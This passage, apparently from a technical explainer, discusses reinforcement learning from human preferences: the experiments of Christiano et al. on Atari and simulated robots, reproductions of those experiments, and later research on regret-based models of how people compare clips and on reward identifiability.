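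Disagreement between the three models is only a rough guide to how useful an answer will be. The models may disagree strongly about which of two crashes is worse, but the answer won't help an agent that already avoids both. APRIL's rule accounts for this by estimating how good the better of two runs is likely to be. Suppose the best run so far is worth 5, and a new run is equally likely to be worth 9 or 1. The expert will keep the better run, so the expected result is (9 + 5) / 2 = 7. A new run equally likely to be worth 5.5 or 4.5 would give only 5.25, even though the expert's choice is just as uncertain. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a rule of this kind would be better in principle, and that choosing pairs by disagreement made some of their agents perform worse.

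### Learning from a reward that keeps changing

The reward model changes as people compare more clips, so it may give the same event a high reward on one day of training and a low reward on the next. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for an event doesn't change. Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods because other researchers had used them successfully with changing rewards.

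Christiano et al. don't explain in detail why policy-gradient methods cope better with a changing reward function, but one likely reason is that these methods learn from fresh experience. For Atari, they used *advantage actor-critic* (A2C), which runs 16 copies of the game and updates the policy after every five steps in each. Each update uses those 80 steps, with rewards from a recent version of the reward model, and A2C then discards them. By contrast, the deep Q-learning methods that made Atari a popular benchmark store a large amount of past experience and learn from it repeatedly. Unless the program recalculates the stored rewards, the agent keeps learning from rewards that the reward model has since corrected.

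Long-term value estimates also take time to adjust when the reward model changes. Suppose the agent expects a reward of 1 at every step forever, which is worth 100 when γ is 0.99. If the reward model now lowers this reward to 0, an algorithm that looks one step ahead will lower its estimate to 99, then to 98.01. After 69 updates the estimate will still be near 50, even if each update replaces the old estimate completely. A2C has this problem too, because its critic estimates long-term values, but looking five steps ahead shortens the delay.

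For the robots, the team used *trust region policy optimisation* (TRPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one update. TRPO normally relies on this limit to keep the agent trying different actions. The limit may not be enough if the reward changes after the agent has settled on one way of acting, because the agent will rarely try the actions that the new reward favours. The team therefore added an *entropy bonus*, a small extra reward for keeping the action probabilities fairly even, and adjusted no other setting of the reinforcement learning algorithms.

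### Keeping up with the agent's new behaviour

Both the clips and the reward change during training. An untrained Pong agent rarely wins a point, so its clips show very little good play. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that the first comparisons hardly covered, such as the cell next to the exit in the corridor example.

The opposite danger comes at the start of training. An agent that learns from a reward model not yet trained on any comparisons will pursue arbitrary rewards and may settle into behaviour that it never gives up. On Atari, the team used four safeguards against these problems.

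For the Atari games, people first compared 500 pairs of clips from an untrained agent that acted at random. For the robots, a quarter of all comparisons, or 175 out of 700, used clips from an untrained agent.

The program then trained the reward model on the Atari comparisons for 200 *epochs*, or full passes through the data, before the agent began to learn.

After that, people answered questions at a falling rate. The rate after *T* steps was roughly proportional to

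$$\frac{5\text{ million}}{T + 5\text{ million}},$$

so it halved after 5 million steps and had dropped to one eleventh by the end of the run. For the robots, the rate halved after 2 million steps. A high early rate gives the agent a useful reward model sooner, and the remaining questions let the model adapt to what the agent does later. Contractors worked at irregular times, so the runs with human feedback followed this schedule only approximately.

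The fourth safeguard was to train the reward model only on the latest 3,000 comparisons, which were kept in a buffer. Without this limit, new comparisons would make up an ever smaller part of the training data, even as the agent reached situations that only those comparisons covered. The program processed about one comparison for every ten steps the agent took, so it went through a full buffer every 30,000 steps, or about once a minute.

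The last two safeguards partly conflict. The table shows how 5,500 comparisons, including the first 500, would accumulate over a run if the rate followed the formula exactly.

| Steps taken by the agent | Rate compared with the start | Total comparisons so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 500 |
| 5 million | 50% | about 1,900 |
| 10 million | 33% | about 2,800 |
| 25 million | 17% | about 4,200 |
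| 50 million | 9% | 5,500 |

By this schedule, the last comparison of the untrained agent leaves the buffer after about 16 million steps. But people answer few questions late in training, so new comparisons replace old ones slowly. At the end of the run, the oldest comparisons in the buffer date from about 8 million steps, and half of all those in the buffer date from before 22 million. So the reward model is still learning mostly from clips of a much less experienced agent, although the program keeps adding clips of the agent's latest play.

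## What Christiano et al. found on Atari and simulated robots

Most parts of this method had appeared before in some form. Two of the three NIPS 2017 reviewers of the paper by Christiano et al. thought it added little to earlier work on preferences, and the team called scale its key contribution. The case for the method therefore rests on its experiments, which tested whether a few hundred or a few thousand judgements from non-experts could replace a reward function on tasks much harder than earlier teams had tried.

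### Fifteen tasks with a hidden reward

The team tested the method on fifteen benchmark tasks and used each task's own reward function only for grading. In eight tasks, a simulated robot has to move forward, reach for a target or balance a pendulum. The other seven are Atari games.

For each task, the team compared agents with three sources of reward. Some learned from people, who made 700 comparisons for a robot task and 5,500 for a game. Others learned from a simulated judge, a program that instantly picks the clip with the higher true reward and answers "tie" if the two are equal. The rest received the true reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. If agents do worse with the simulated judge than with the true reward, the loss comes from learning through comparisons. If they do worse with people than with the simulated judge, the loss comes from having people answer.

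On the robots, the simulated judge made 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons. The paper gives the same numbers for Atari, but this is apparently a mistake, since it then discusses games in which the judge made 3,300 comparisons. Further tests on Atari used 5,500.

The team removed the score display and the early endings, which could have given the agent hints. They also blanked out the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro, a racing game. In every game except Pong, they replaced the end of an episode with a penalty in the simulated judge's calculations, so that the judge would still favor staying alive.

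Christiano and colleagues also changed the robots' true reward. The standard versions of these tasks penalise large torques, the turning forces in the robot's joints, but the team removed this penalty because people can't see torque in a video. This makes the comparison between people and the simulated judge fairer, but it also means the experiments don't cover tasks in which the person judging can't see something important.

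### Robots that nearly matched the true reward

With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight robot tasks. Average performance was similar, but learning was less stable and the results varied more. People's comparisons were usually only slightly less useful than the simulated judge's. In the worst case they were half as efficient, so 700 comparisons from people were about as useful as 350 from the simulated judge.

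Agents trained with 1,400 simulated comparisons did slightly better than agents that received the true reward. This is surprising because the comparisons were generated solely from the true reward and showed only which of two clips had more of it. One reviewer argued that the agents trained with comparisons should do strictly worse and asked for a more rigorous analysis.

The team's main explanation is *reward shaping*, which means rewarding progress towards a goal as well as the goal itself. If good events usually follow a certain movement, the two will often appear in the same clip, and the reward model may learn to reward the movement as well. The agent then gets a useful signal earlier than it would from the true reward. Matthew Rahtz, who rebuilt the method as a side project, describes a hint of this in Pong in the notes to his code, *Reproduction of OpenAI and DeepMind's Deep Reinforcement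 Learning from Human Preferences*. The reward model seemed to give a small reward whenever the agent hit the ball, although the simulated preferences were based only on points.

Christiano and colleagues did not test this explanation separately. In the conference version, they add that the advantage might come from small changes in the relative size of the rewards or from the entropy bonus they added when agents learned from the reward model, which may have led those agents to explore more.

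On Ant, a four-legged robot, people's comparisons worked better than the simulated judge's. The team had told contractors to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and to consider its speed only if both robots were upright or neither was. The true reward also contained a bonus for staying upright, but the bonus helped less than the contractors' judgements. Here human judgement conveyed something more useful than a formula, but because the researchers came up with the rule, the result doesn't show that the contractors would have noticed the importance of standing upright by themselves.

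The instructions for Reacher, in which a robot arm has to keep its tip close to a red dot, were just as specific. The team told people that a clip where the tip was near the dot part of the time and far away the rest was worse than one where it stayed at a middling distance throughout. If the distance is 0 for half of the first clip and 2 for the other half, and always 1 in the second, the average distance is 1 in both. But the average squared distance is 2 in the first and 1 in the second, so the instruction brings people's judgments closer to those of a formula that uses squared distances. Even if the contractors were non-experts, they were applying criteria from experts who knew the task's reward function.

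For Reacher and Cheetah, one of the paper's authors gave the feedback because time was short. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, while the other robot results are averages of five. The team attributes the irregular curve for Hopper to one contractor who departed from the usual feedback schedule.

### Mixed results on Atari

The Atari games were harder. This table shows what the team told contractors to look for and how well the method worked with the simulated judge.

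| Game | Instructions to contractors | Simulated judge compared with the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | Shoot enemy ships; being shot is very bad | Equal or close, even with 3,300 comparisons |
| Pong | Get the ball past the opponent; don't let it past you | Equal or close, even with 3,300 comparisons |
| Seaquest | Shoot fish and submarines, pick up divers; don't run out of air or get hit | Close in the end, but slower |
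| Qbert | Change the colour of blocks; don't fall off or hit enemies | Close in the end, but slower |
| SpaceInvaders | Shoot enemy ships; being shot is very bad | Never equal, but often passed the first level |
| Breakout | Hit the ball, break blocks; don't lose the ball | Never equal; scored 20, or 50 with enough comparisons |
| Enduro | Pass cars; don't let them pass you | Difficult to learn with either |

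The simulated judge always applied the true reward correctly, so human error can't explain the shortfall on SpaceInvaders and Breakout. The shortfall came from converting scores into comparisons and then estimating a reward from those comparisons.

In most games, people's comparisons worked about as well as the same number from the simulated judge, or slightly worse. Often, 5,500 comparisons from people worked about as well as 3,300 from the simulated judge. Christiano and colleagues suggest the gap arose because contractors made mistakes or disagreed with each other. The contractors also worked irregularly, so one stage of the agent's learning might get many comparisons and the next only a few.

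The clearest failure was Qbert, in which the player hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its blocks. With human feedback, the agent never learned to beat the first level. With comparisons from the simulated judge, it eventually did nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning, so an agent could learn the goal of the game from comparisons. The team suspects that people found the short clips confusing. A program can simply count the points in 1.7 seconds of play, but a person has to work out where the player is going and which blocks have changed.

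In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues write more harshly that the method "failed to work at all" in a couple of games such as Qbert and Breakout. The paper's text gives Breakout scores (20 or 50 points) only for training with the simulated judge, so they do not contradict the announcement if it refers to human feedback.

### Why people did better on Enduro

In Enduro, the agent scores by passing other cars, which an agent acting at random rarely does. The ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm therefore had almost nothing to learn from. The simulated judge had the same problem because it compared clips by score. If the agent was catching up with a car in one clip and falling behind in the other, but passed nobody in either, both clips scored zero and the judge called them a tie.

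Christiano and colleagues report that, in the Atari driving game Enduro, contractors comparing pairs of clips tended to favor any progress towards passing cars. The reward model trained on these comparisons could therefore encourage the agent to catch up with other cars before it had learned to pass them. This agent did better than one trained on the game's own score.

This supports the team's argument that people can provide a better-shaped reward than the benchmark does. Leike and colleagues describe the result as superhuman. But other researchers had achieved comparable performance with DQN, a deep Q-learning algorithm that learned from the ordinary score. Human feedback had helped one algorithm overcome a difficulty in exploration that DQN could overcome without it. The result also came from a single run.

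OpenAI's animations illustrate more generally what the reward models learned. According to OpenAI, an agent in Seaquest learned to value oxygen, and one in Enduro learned to recover from crashes. The contractors' list of dangers for Seaquest included running out of air, so the reward model may have learned the importance of oxygen directly from their choices.

### A backflip, a one-legged run and a polite driver

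The method is most useful when no reward function exists, so the team also taught agents three behaviours that the benchmarks did not reward.

The simulated robot Hopper learned from 900 human comparisons to do a backflip, land upright and start again. The comparisons took less than an hour of human time, while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, also made in under an hour.

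In Enduro, the agent learned to drive alongside other cars instead of overtaking them, after about 1,300 comparisons. It stayed almost exactly level with moving cars for much of the episode, although changes in the background disrupted this behaviour. The game's score rewards overtaking, so an agent that had somehow learned from the score on the screen would have tried to pass.

The authors gave all the feedback for these behaviours and also judged the results. They published videos that show Hopper flipping, but did not report how often a flip failed or ask outsiders to rate the behaviour. The experiments show that people who understand the method can use it to specify a new behaviour in an hour, but not how well a newcomer would do without the authors' knowledge of which clips need judging and what a robot can physically do.

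### How much human time the method saved

Christiano and colleagues claim that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's experience. This is correct for Atari, where the clips covered at most 0.55% of a run. The abstract in the conference listing and DeepMind's announcement both give about 0.1%, but that would correspond to only 1,000 pairs in a full Atari run.

For the new behaviours, people saw a slightly larger share of the agent's experience, just over 1%. If the 900 comparisons for the backflip used the usual 1.5-second clips, people saw up to 45 minutes out of 70 hours, or 1.1%. The even-paced driver trained for only 4 million frames, and its 1,300 comparisons covered up to 65,000 of them, or 1.6%. The percentage was smaller on the standard Atari tasks partly because those runs were longer, so it doesn't reliably show how little feedback a new task will need.

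The team also says that the method reduces the necessary human interaction by roughly a factor of a thousand. In an Atari run, the agent took about 9,100 steps for each comparison and 182 for each step that a person saw. The claimed saving lies between these two figures, and the right figure depends on whether one counts comparisons or the amount of video watched.

Christiano et al. estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 comparisons cost $36 in labour, assuming five hours at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were already similar, they argued that further reductions in human feedback would bring diminishing returns.

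The estimate is on the low side. At five seconds per comparison, the upper end of the contractors' average, 5,500 comparisons take 7.6 hours and cost about $55. The estimate also leaves out the researchers' time and any failed runs. In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues, three of the paper's authors, wrote that people might have to review thousands of pairs of clips and that this number would have to fall before the method suited real-world problems. Still, a few dollars more or less do not change the main result that a complete Atari run needed only about a day of human work.

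### Comparisons against scores

The team ran *ablations*, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system, to find out which parts of the method mattered. The simulated judge supplied the comparisons. The robot experiments used 700 comparisons and five runs, and the Atari experiments used about 5,500 comparisons and three runs.

In one ablation, the judge gave each clip's total true reward instead of comparing clips, and the program trained the reward model to predict that number. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though a number contains much more information than a choice between two clips. Christiano and colleagues think this is because the size of the rewards varied so much.

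An invented example shows how that can cause trouble. Three clips have true totals of 2, 4 and 200. Two reward models make these predictions:

| | Clip worth 2 | Clip worth 4 | Clip worth 200 | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 3 | 200 | 2 |
| Model B | 2 | 4 | 180 | 400 |

Training on squared error favours model A, even though it does not distinguish between the two weaker clips, while training on comparisons favours model B, which ranks all three correctly. Early in training, when nearly all of the agent's clips are poor, ranking the poor clips correctly matters more than predicting the exact value of an excellent one.

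On Atari, Christiano et al. clipped the rewards so that the model only had to predict their sign. Comparisons and scores then gave very different results in individual games, but neither was better overall. Comparisons may therefore have worked better on the robots only because of how the scores were fitted.

This ablation also doesn't test the team's main reason for choosing comparisons, which was that people give them more consistently than numerical scores. It used a simulated judge, whose scoring standard doesn't drift as a person's might. Christiano and colleagues report no experiment that measured people's consistency.

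More recent research has looked for feedback that is as easy to give as a comparison but carries more information. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites work in which graded comparisons, where a person can indicate how strongly they prefer one clip, outperformed plain choices between two clips. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback, including comparisons and ratings from 1 to 10. They produced the ratings by dividing the range of returns into ten equal parts.

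Neither ratings nor comparisons were generally best. The most successful kinds of feedback were descriptions, which give a reward to a group of similar states and actions, and comparisons between two such groups. An experiment with people could easily produce a different ranking, because the simulated judge could calculate a group's average true reward exactly, whereas a person would have to judge how desirable the group was from an abstract description of, say, joint angles and velocities.

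### Single frames and other ablations

The team also replaced the robots' clips with single frames. This changed performance greatly, and Christiano and colleagues say they would have needed significantly more comparisons to match the results from clips. Clips work better because each comparison gives the model evidence about more behaviour. People's difficulty in understanding still images cannot explain the result, since the simulated judge can read the reward of one frame as easily as that of a clip.

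Longer clips were more informative per comparison but less informative per frame, because the person still gave only one answer for the whole clip. According to the conference version, cutting clips to less than one or two seconds did not noticeably reduce the time people needed for each one in early experiments. Atari clips also gave people context that single frames lacked, although the team did not run the single-frame ablation on Atari, where the reward model always takes four frames together as input.

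One further ablation removed the ensemble of reward models, and another removed the ℓ2 penalty. Christiano and colleagues plot the results but do not discuss them. The version without an ensemble also used randomly chosen clips, because a single model provides no disagreement to guide the choice. Any change in performance could therefore come from the different clips, the single model, or both.

### Attempts to reproduce the results

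Rahtz's project provides independent evidence that the method works and that some of these parts are unnecessary. He used simulated comparisons to train an agent to play Pong, and human comparisons to train another to drive alongside other cars in Enduro. His system had one reward model instead of three, no ℓ2 penalty and no allowance for random answers. It chose clips at random and presented them for comparison at a constant rate.

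The Enduro agent took about two and a half hours to train, including an hour to collect the first 500 comparisons. Rahtz made the task easier by ending each episode before the weather changed, which avoided the background problem the original team had reported. He also noticed that a person judges nearly every possible position of the car on the track. A reward model could do well by memorising these positions, so success in Enduro is limited evidence that it can generalise to situations nobody has judged.

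Getting the system to work was much harder than its simple design suggests. Rahtz (2018), in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, describes eight months of spare-time work and about $850 of computing. Predicting people's choices well was evidently not enough to make a reward useful to an agent. A mistake in how his program normalised rewards and pixels held him up for a couple of months, during which the reward model predicted preferences accurately but agents trained on its rewards did not learn. Later, he corrected an error in how he had applied dropout, and training stopped working even though the model's accuracy looked exactly the same.

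Rahtz also repeated a successful run on his simplest task, moving a dot to the centre of a square. With the same settings, only one of three new runs succeeded. This shows why the 2017 team's single runs with human feedback are a serious weakness, especially for Ant and Enduro, where the claim that people did better than the simulated judge depends on one run each. It doesn't show that the team's results were lucky, because Rahtz used a different program and task.

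The closest follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), shares three authors with the original paper. It combined comparisons with recordings of expert play on nine games. Without using the game score, its agents beat an imitation learning baseline in seven games and were strictly superhuman in two. The agents were based on DQN, so the approach does not depend on the policy gradient methods that Christiano and colleagues had preferred. However, using demonstrations again requires someone who can perform the task, and it means these results cannot show how far comparisons alone would have got.

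Metz and colleagues more recently reported results on five of the same kinds of simulated robot task (Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah and Ant). They trained the reward models beforehand on 10,000 simulated clips of up to 50 steps, about seven times as many clips as 700 comparisons contain. Agents trained with some kinds of feedback matched the expert agents on three of the ten tasks in the study. On Swimmer and Ant, agents performed significantly worse than with the true reward, whereas Christiano et al. had come close to it on both.

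Metz and colleagues used newer versions of the tasks and a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so their study is not a direct replication. They also kept the reward model fixed while the agent learned, although their clips came from agents at many stages of training. The 2017 agents needed far fewer comparisons partly because people, or the simulated judge, kept comparing clips of the agents' current behavior during training.

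## What a comparison between two clips says about the reward

The method of Christiano et al. assumes that people tend to pick the clip with the higher total reward, but it can work even if they don't. The contractors who compared clips of Enduro fit this assumption poorly, since they favoured progress towards passing a car even when neither clip contained any points. They may have been judging by a reward other than the game's score, or by what each clip was likely to lead to.

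In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people consider where a clip is leading when they judge it. They propose that people compare clips by *regret*, or how far the behaviour falls short of the best available.

### Two clips from the corridor

Suppose the corridor agent loses one point per step and γ is 1. In the first clip, it walks from cell 1 to cell 4, and in the second, it walks from cell 4 back to cell 1. Each clip has a total reward of −3, so summed reward predicts that people will pick each clip equally often.

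To calculate the regret of a clip, let $V^*(s)$ be the value of a state under the best policy. If chance plays no part in what happens, then

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big).$$

| Clip | Value at the start | Reward in the clip | Value at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 to cell 4 | −4 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| Cell 4 to cell 1 | −1 | −3 | −4 | 6 |

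Each step to the left has a regret of 2, one point for the step itself and one for the step needed to undo it. The regret model uses the same Bradley–Terry formula, with each clip's negated regret in place of its total reward. It therefore gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-6})$, or 0.998, that a person prefers the first clip.

The same problem arises in any task where the reward stays constant until the end, such as chess or a race against the clock. The worse clip can even have the higher summed reward. In one of the team's examples, one clip ends with a car speeding towards a brick wall, while in the other a car avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the scrape has reduced the reward so far, so the car about to crash has the higher total.

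When chance plays a part, Knox and colleagues judge the decisions in a clip and ignore the luck. They add up $V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$, the negative of the optimal policy's advantage, over the steps of the clip. Buying a lottery ticket then counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

### What people chose in a delivery game

The team tested both models on a game in which a delivery van drives around a 10-by-10 grid. A move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick, a coin gives back $1 and a roadblock costs another $1. The van earns $50 at its destination and loses $50 if it hits a sheep, and either event ends the episode. Workers on Mechanical Turk learned these amounts, practised driving the van and compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. The team removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

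Regret predicted the choices better, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to probabilities of roughly 0.57 for people's actual answers under regret and 0.54 under summed reward, so both models left most of the variation unexplained. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to favour the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more (a rank correlation of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001), which summed reward can't explain.

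The team then split the comparisons into smaller sets and used both models to learn a reward function from each set. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With about 180 or more, both models always did, though the regret model still performed slightly better. Before this test, the team had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the summed-reward model's results. Without that batch, the agents trained on summed reward did worse than an agent acting at random.

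The study covers one small game, and its participants had learned what everything in it was worth, whereas people who judge a backflip have no such values to go by. On the other hand, the team deliberately made the best route hard to find from most cells, which works against the regret model because that model assumes people can recognise the best behaviour.

Regret is also much harder to compute than summed reward, which only requires adding up the reward model's outputs. Regret requires the value of each state under the best policy, and that policy can change whenever the program adjusts its reward estimate. As a shortcut, Knox and colleagues worked out in advance what a set of policies would encounter in the long run, then used the policies that scored best under each new reward estimate. They considered it an open problem to do something similar for tasks as complex as dialogue.

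### Mistaking advantage for reward

Most programs therefore still assume that people choose by summed reward. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a program learns if people choose by regret instead.

Both models add up one number per step and compare the totals. This number is the reward in the summed-reward model and the optimal advantage, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, in the regret model. The program fits the numbers that best explain people's choices, so it will learn an estimate of the optimal advantage, which its designer will then use as a reward. In the corridor, where the true reward is −1 for every step, the program would instead learn 0 for a step right and −2 for a step left, except in cell 1, where a step left doesn't move the agent and the program would learn −1.

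If these estimates are exact, the mistake is harmless. An agent that maximises their sum can get at most 0, and only by stepping right every time. In general, the best action in every state has an advantage of 0, so the best policies are the same as under the true reward, whatever the discount factor.

The agent may even learn faster from the learned advantages than from the true reward, because it loses points as soon as it makes a wrong move. On 100 small tasks, Q-learning needed less experience with the learned advantages. This could help explain why people's comparisons worked so well on Enduro, but not why robots trained on 1,400 simulated comparisons beat those trained on the true reward, since the simulated judge compared summed rewards.

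The mistake can do harm when the estimates are slightly off. Suppose the program learns 1.5 for a step right and −0.5 for a step left. The difference is still 2, so the predictions for clips of equal length stay the same. But each round trip of a step right and a step left now earns 1 point, and an agent that doesn't discount will repeat it forever. TAMER agents that looked ahead had the same problem when their trainers praised them generously. If every round trip has a negative total, the agent will instead end the episode whenever it can, even in a task where it should keep going.

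Knox and colleagues compared this use of the estimates with a simpler one, in which the agent always takes the action with the highest estimated advantage. In 1,080 runs on 90 small grid tasks, the two agents performed differently in only 75. In 73 of those, the team could predict which agent would do better from whether the best round trip's total was positive or negative and whether the agent ought to finish the task.

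Like TAMER, the simpler agent needs no reinforcement learning, and adding a constant to every estimate doesn't affect it. But it depends on people choosing by regret. If their choices reflected summed reward, the program would learn −1 for every step in the corridor, and the agent would have no basis for going right. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna et al., 2023) goes further by training the policy directly on regret-based comparisons, without a reward model.

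Knox and colleagues think that developers of chat models may have been learning advantages without realising it. The developers fit a reward model to comparisons between single responses, then train the language model to maximise the score of its next response alone, as if γ were 0. Ignoring later rewards is odd in a conversation with several turns, but it makes sense if the scores are advantages, because the response with the highest advantage is also the best in the long run.

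### Teaching people to choose as the program assumes

Designers can also keep the formula and try to change how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this, mainly with the delivery game, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They compared each group they tried to influence with a control group that received no such guidance.

| What the team did | People per group | Shift towards summed reward | Shift towards regret |
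|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's total reward or regret | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Taught it in one game and tested it in another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Changed the question | 9 | Small (p < 0.05) | Small, not significant |

Displaying those numbers is only a proof of concept, because a designer who could calculate them would already know the reward. Changing the question takes no extra effort. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

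Changing the wording of the question can also have the opposite of the intended effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that send the van to a random place, the team asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider how the clip had turned out, including luck. Instead, the question significantly shifted their choices towards regret, which ignores luck. The p-values from these tests probably overstate the certainty, because the tests treat every comparison as independent even though only nine or ten people supplied all the comparisons in a group.

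The study gives the regret model some further support. In the second game, people without any guidance followed regret more closely than trained people followed summed reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that training towards regret failed there partly because people were already close to it and partly because calculating regret had tired them.

In most cases, the team learned better reward functions from the people it had influenced. The exception was the group that learned to calculate summed reward and then judged clips from the same game. This group's choices matched the formula more closely, but the reward functions learned from them performed poorly. The team attributes this to a limit of summed reward itself, which would remain even if everyone followed the formula perfectly.

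### What perfect data can't settle

A reward function is *identifiable* from comparisons if unlimited data would narrow it down enough to determine the best policies. The 2022 paper proves that the reward function is identifiable when people compare clips by regret, but not always when they compare them by summed reward.

One reason is that a constant added to the reward for every step cancels out when two clips of equal length are compared. If each step in the corridor earned +1 instead of −1, the two three-step clips would total 3 each instead of −3 each, and people would still have no preference. But the agent would behave differently, because it would stay in the corridor forever to collect points instead of hurrying to the exit. Christiano and colleagues noted that comparisons leave this constant "underdetermined", which did no harm in their tasks because episodes couldn't end early.

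If people choose by regret, their comparisons do reveal the constant. With +1 per step, the best policy is to stay in the corridor, so stepping out would be the worst move instead of the best.

Designers who keep using summed reward can let clips continue past the end of an episode, with a reward of 0 for each extra step. Suppose one clip shows the agent leaving from cell 4, followed by two empty steps, and another shows it walking from cell 1 to cell 4. The totals are −1 and −3 if the reward for each real step is −1, but 1 and 3 if it is 1, so people's choices now distinguish the two cases. When Knox and colleagues added such steps to simulated comparisons, the highest estimated advantage in each state moved closer to 0, as it should, but didn't reach it.

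Summed reward can also fail because perfectly consistent choices reveal only the order of the outcomes. In another example from the 2022 paper, the agent can play safe for a reward of 0 or take a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10 points. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, someone who never makes mistakes will rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, so the agent can't learn whether to gamble from their comparisons, however many they make.

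How often people make mistakes can supply the missing information. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person wrongly ranks playing safe above winning about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11, and about once in 8,000 if it is 9. In practice, nobody could measure such rare mistakes, especially if people also press random keys 10% of the time. If all the rewards were ten times smaller, the mistake rates would be 25% and 29%, and about a thousand comparisons would be enough to distinguish them. But this only works if people's mistakes follow the formula. If someone takes more care when the stakes are high, the program would get the size of the prize wrong.

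The overall scale of the rewards depends on the same assumption. If the program doubles every reward and also doubles the assumed noise in people's choices, its predictions stay the same. The scale doesn't affect which policy is best, so programs fix the assumed noise and let it determine the scale.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a general way to analyse these problems. They group all the reward functions that would produce the same data. If every function in a group leads to the same best policies, someone who only wants a good policy doesn't need to know which function is the right one. They assume that people judge by summed reward and that data is unlimited.

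| What people compare | What the data leave open |
|---|---|
| Clips of any length, with Bradley–Terry mistakes | Only the rewards of impossible events |
| Whole runs, with Bradley–Terry mistakes | How the reward is spread over a run, and the rewards of events the agent can't reach |
| Clips of any length, without mistakes | At least the scale, and in some tasks everything except the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |

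A constant can be detected in the first row, but not in the corridor example, because Skalse and colleagues allow comparisons between clips of different lengths, even between a single step and an empty clip. Someone who prefers the empty clip to the step reveals that the step's reward is negative. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of limits on clip length, such as the fixed length used by Christiano et al., to future work.

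The second row is relevant to the dispute between regret and summed reward. *Potential shaping* gives each state a number and adds the change in that number to the reward of every step. Over a whole run, these changes add up to the last state's number minus the first's. Shaping never changes the best policies. When transitions are deterministic, the optimal advantage is exactly the true reward after shaping with $V^*$. Summed reward and regret therefore predict the same choice between two runs that start in the same state and continue to the end.

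*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole runs partly because its experiments use simulated judges, and a judge that adds up the rewards within short clips would give answers that don't match people's. Comparing whole runs gives less information about each step than comparing short clips does.

### The best policy or the agent's current one

Knox and colleagues measure regret against the best policy, whereas COACH interprets feedback on a single action relative to the agent's current policy. The regret study can't show which of these baselines people use when they compare clips, because its participants judged clips in random order and didn't watch an agent learn.

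*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho et al., 2025) defines regret as the expected return under the best policy minus the return achieved under the policy that produced the clip. When a coin-tossing agent steps right in cell 3 of the corridor, the best policy would earn −2 from there, but this agent can expect −9. Its regret is 7 by this definition and 0 by Knox's. Cho and colleagues argue that a program has to account for which policy produced each clip, or it will attribute an agent's poor results to chance.

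The standard might also be the person's own expectations. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) assumes that people add the reward in the clip to the reward they believe will follow it, and shows that a program can still infer people's goals whatever they believe about the future. This model doesn't subtract the value of the starting state, so its predictions can differ from those of the regret model even if people's beliefs are correct. Suppose the agent steps from cell 1 to cell 2 in one clip and from cell 4 to cell 3 in another. The regret model gives a probability of 0.88 that a person prefers the first clip, because the agent is moving towards the exit. Marklund and Van Roy's model gives a probability of 0.73 that the person prefers the second, because the agent is still closer to the exit.

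*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) adopts this model. *SP3O* (2026) proposes another model between summed reward and regret. It includes the value of the clip's last state and action without making all the assumptions that regret requires. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) defends regret even for tasks with no randomness, and applies it to feedback on a language model's intermediate reasoning steps.

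We can't tell from an algorithm's success which of these models describes people, because programs based on summed reward have done well on choices that seem to follow regret. The best evidence would come from an experiment like the one with the virtual dogs, but using comparisons. One group would watch an agent that tosses a coin at every step in the corridor, and another would watch an agent that always steps right. Both groups would then compare the same two clips, one of a step right from cell 1 and the other of a step right from cell 3.

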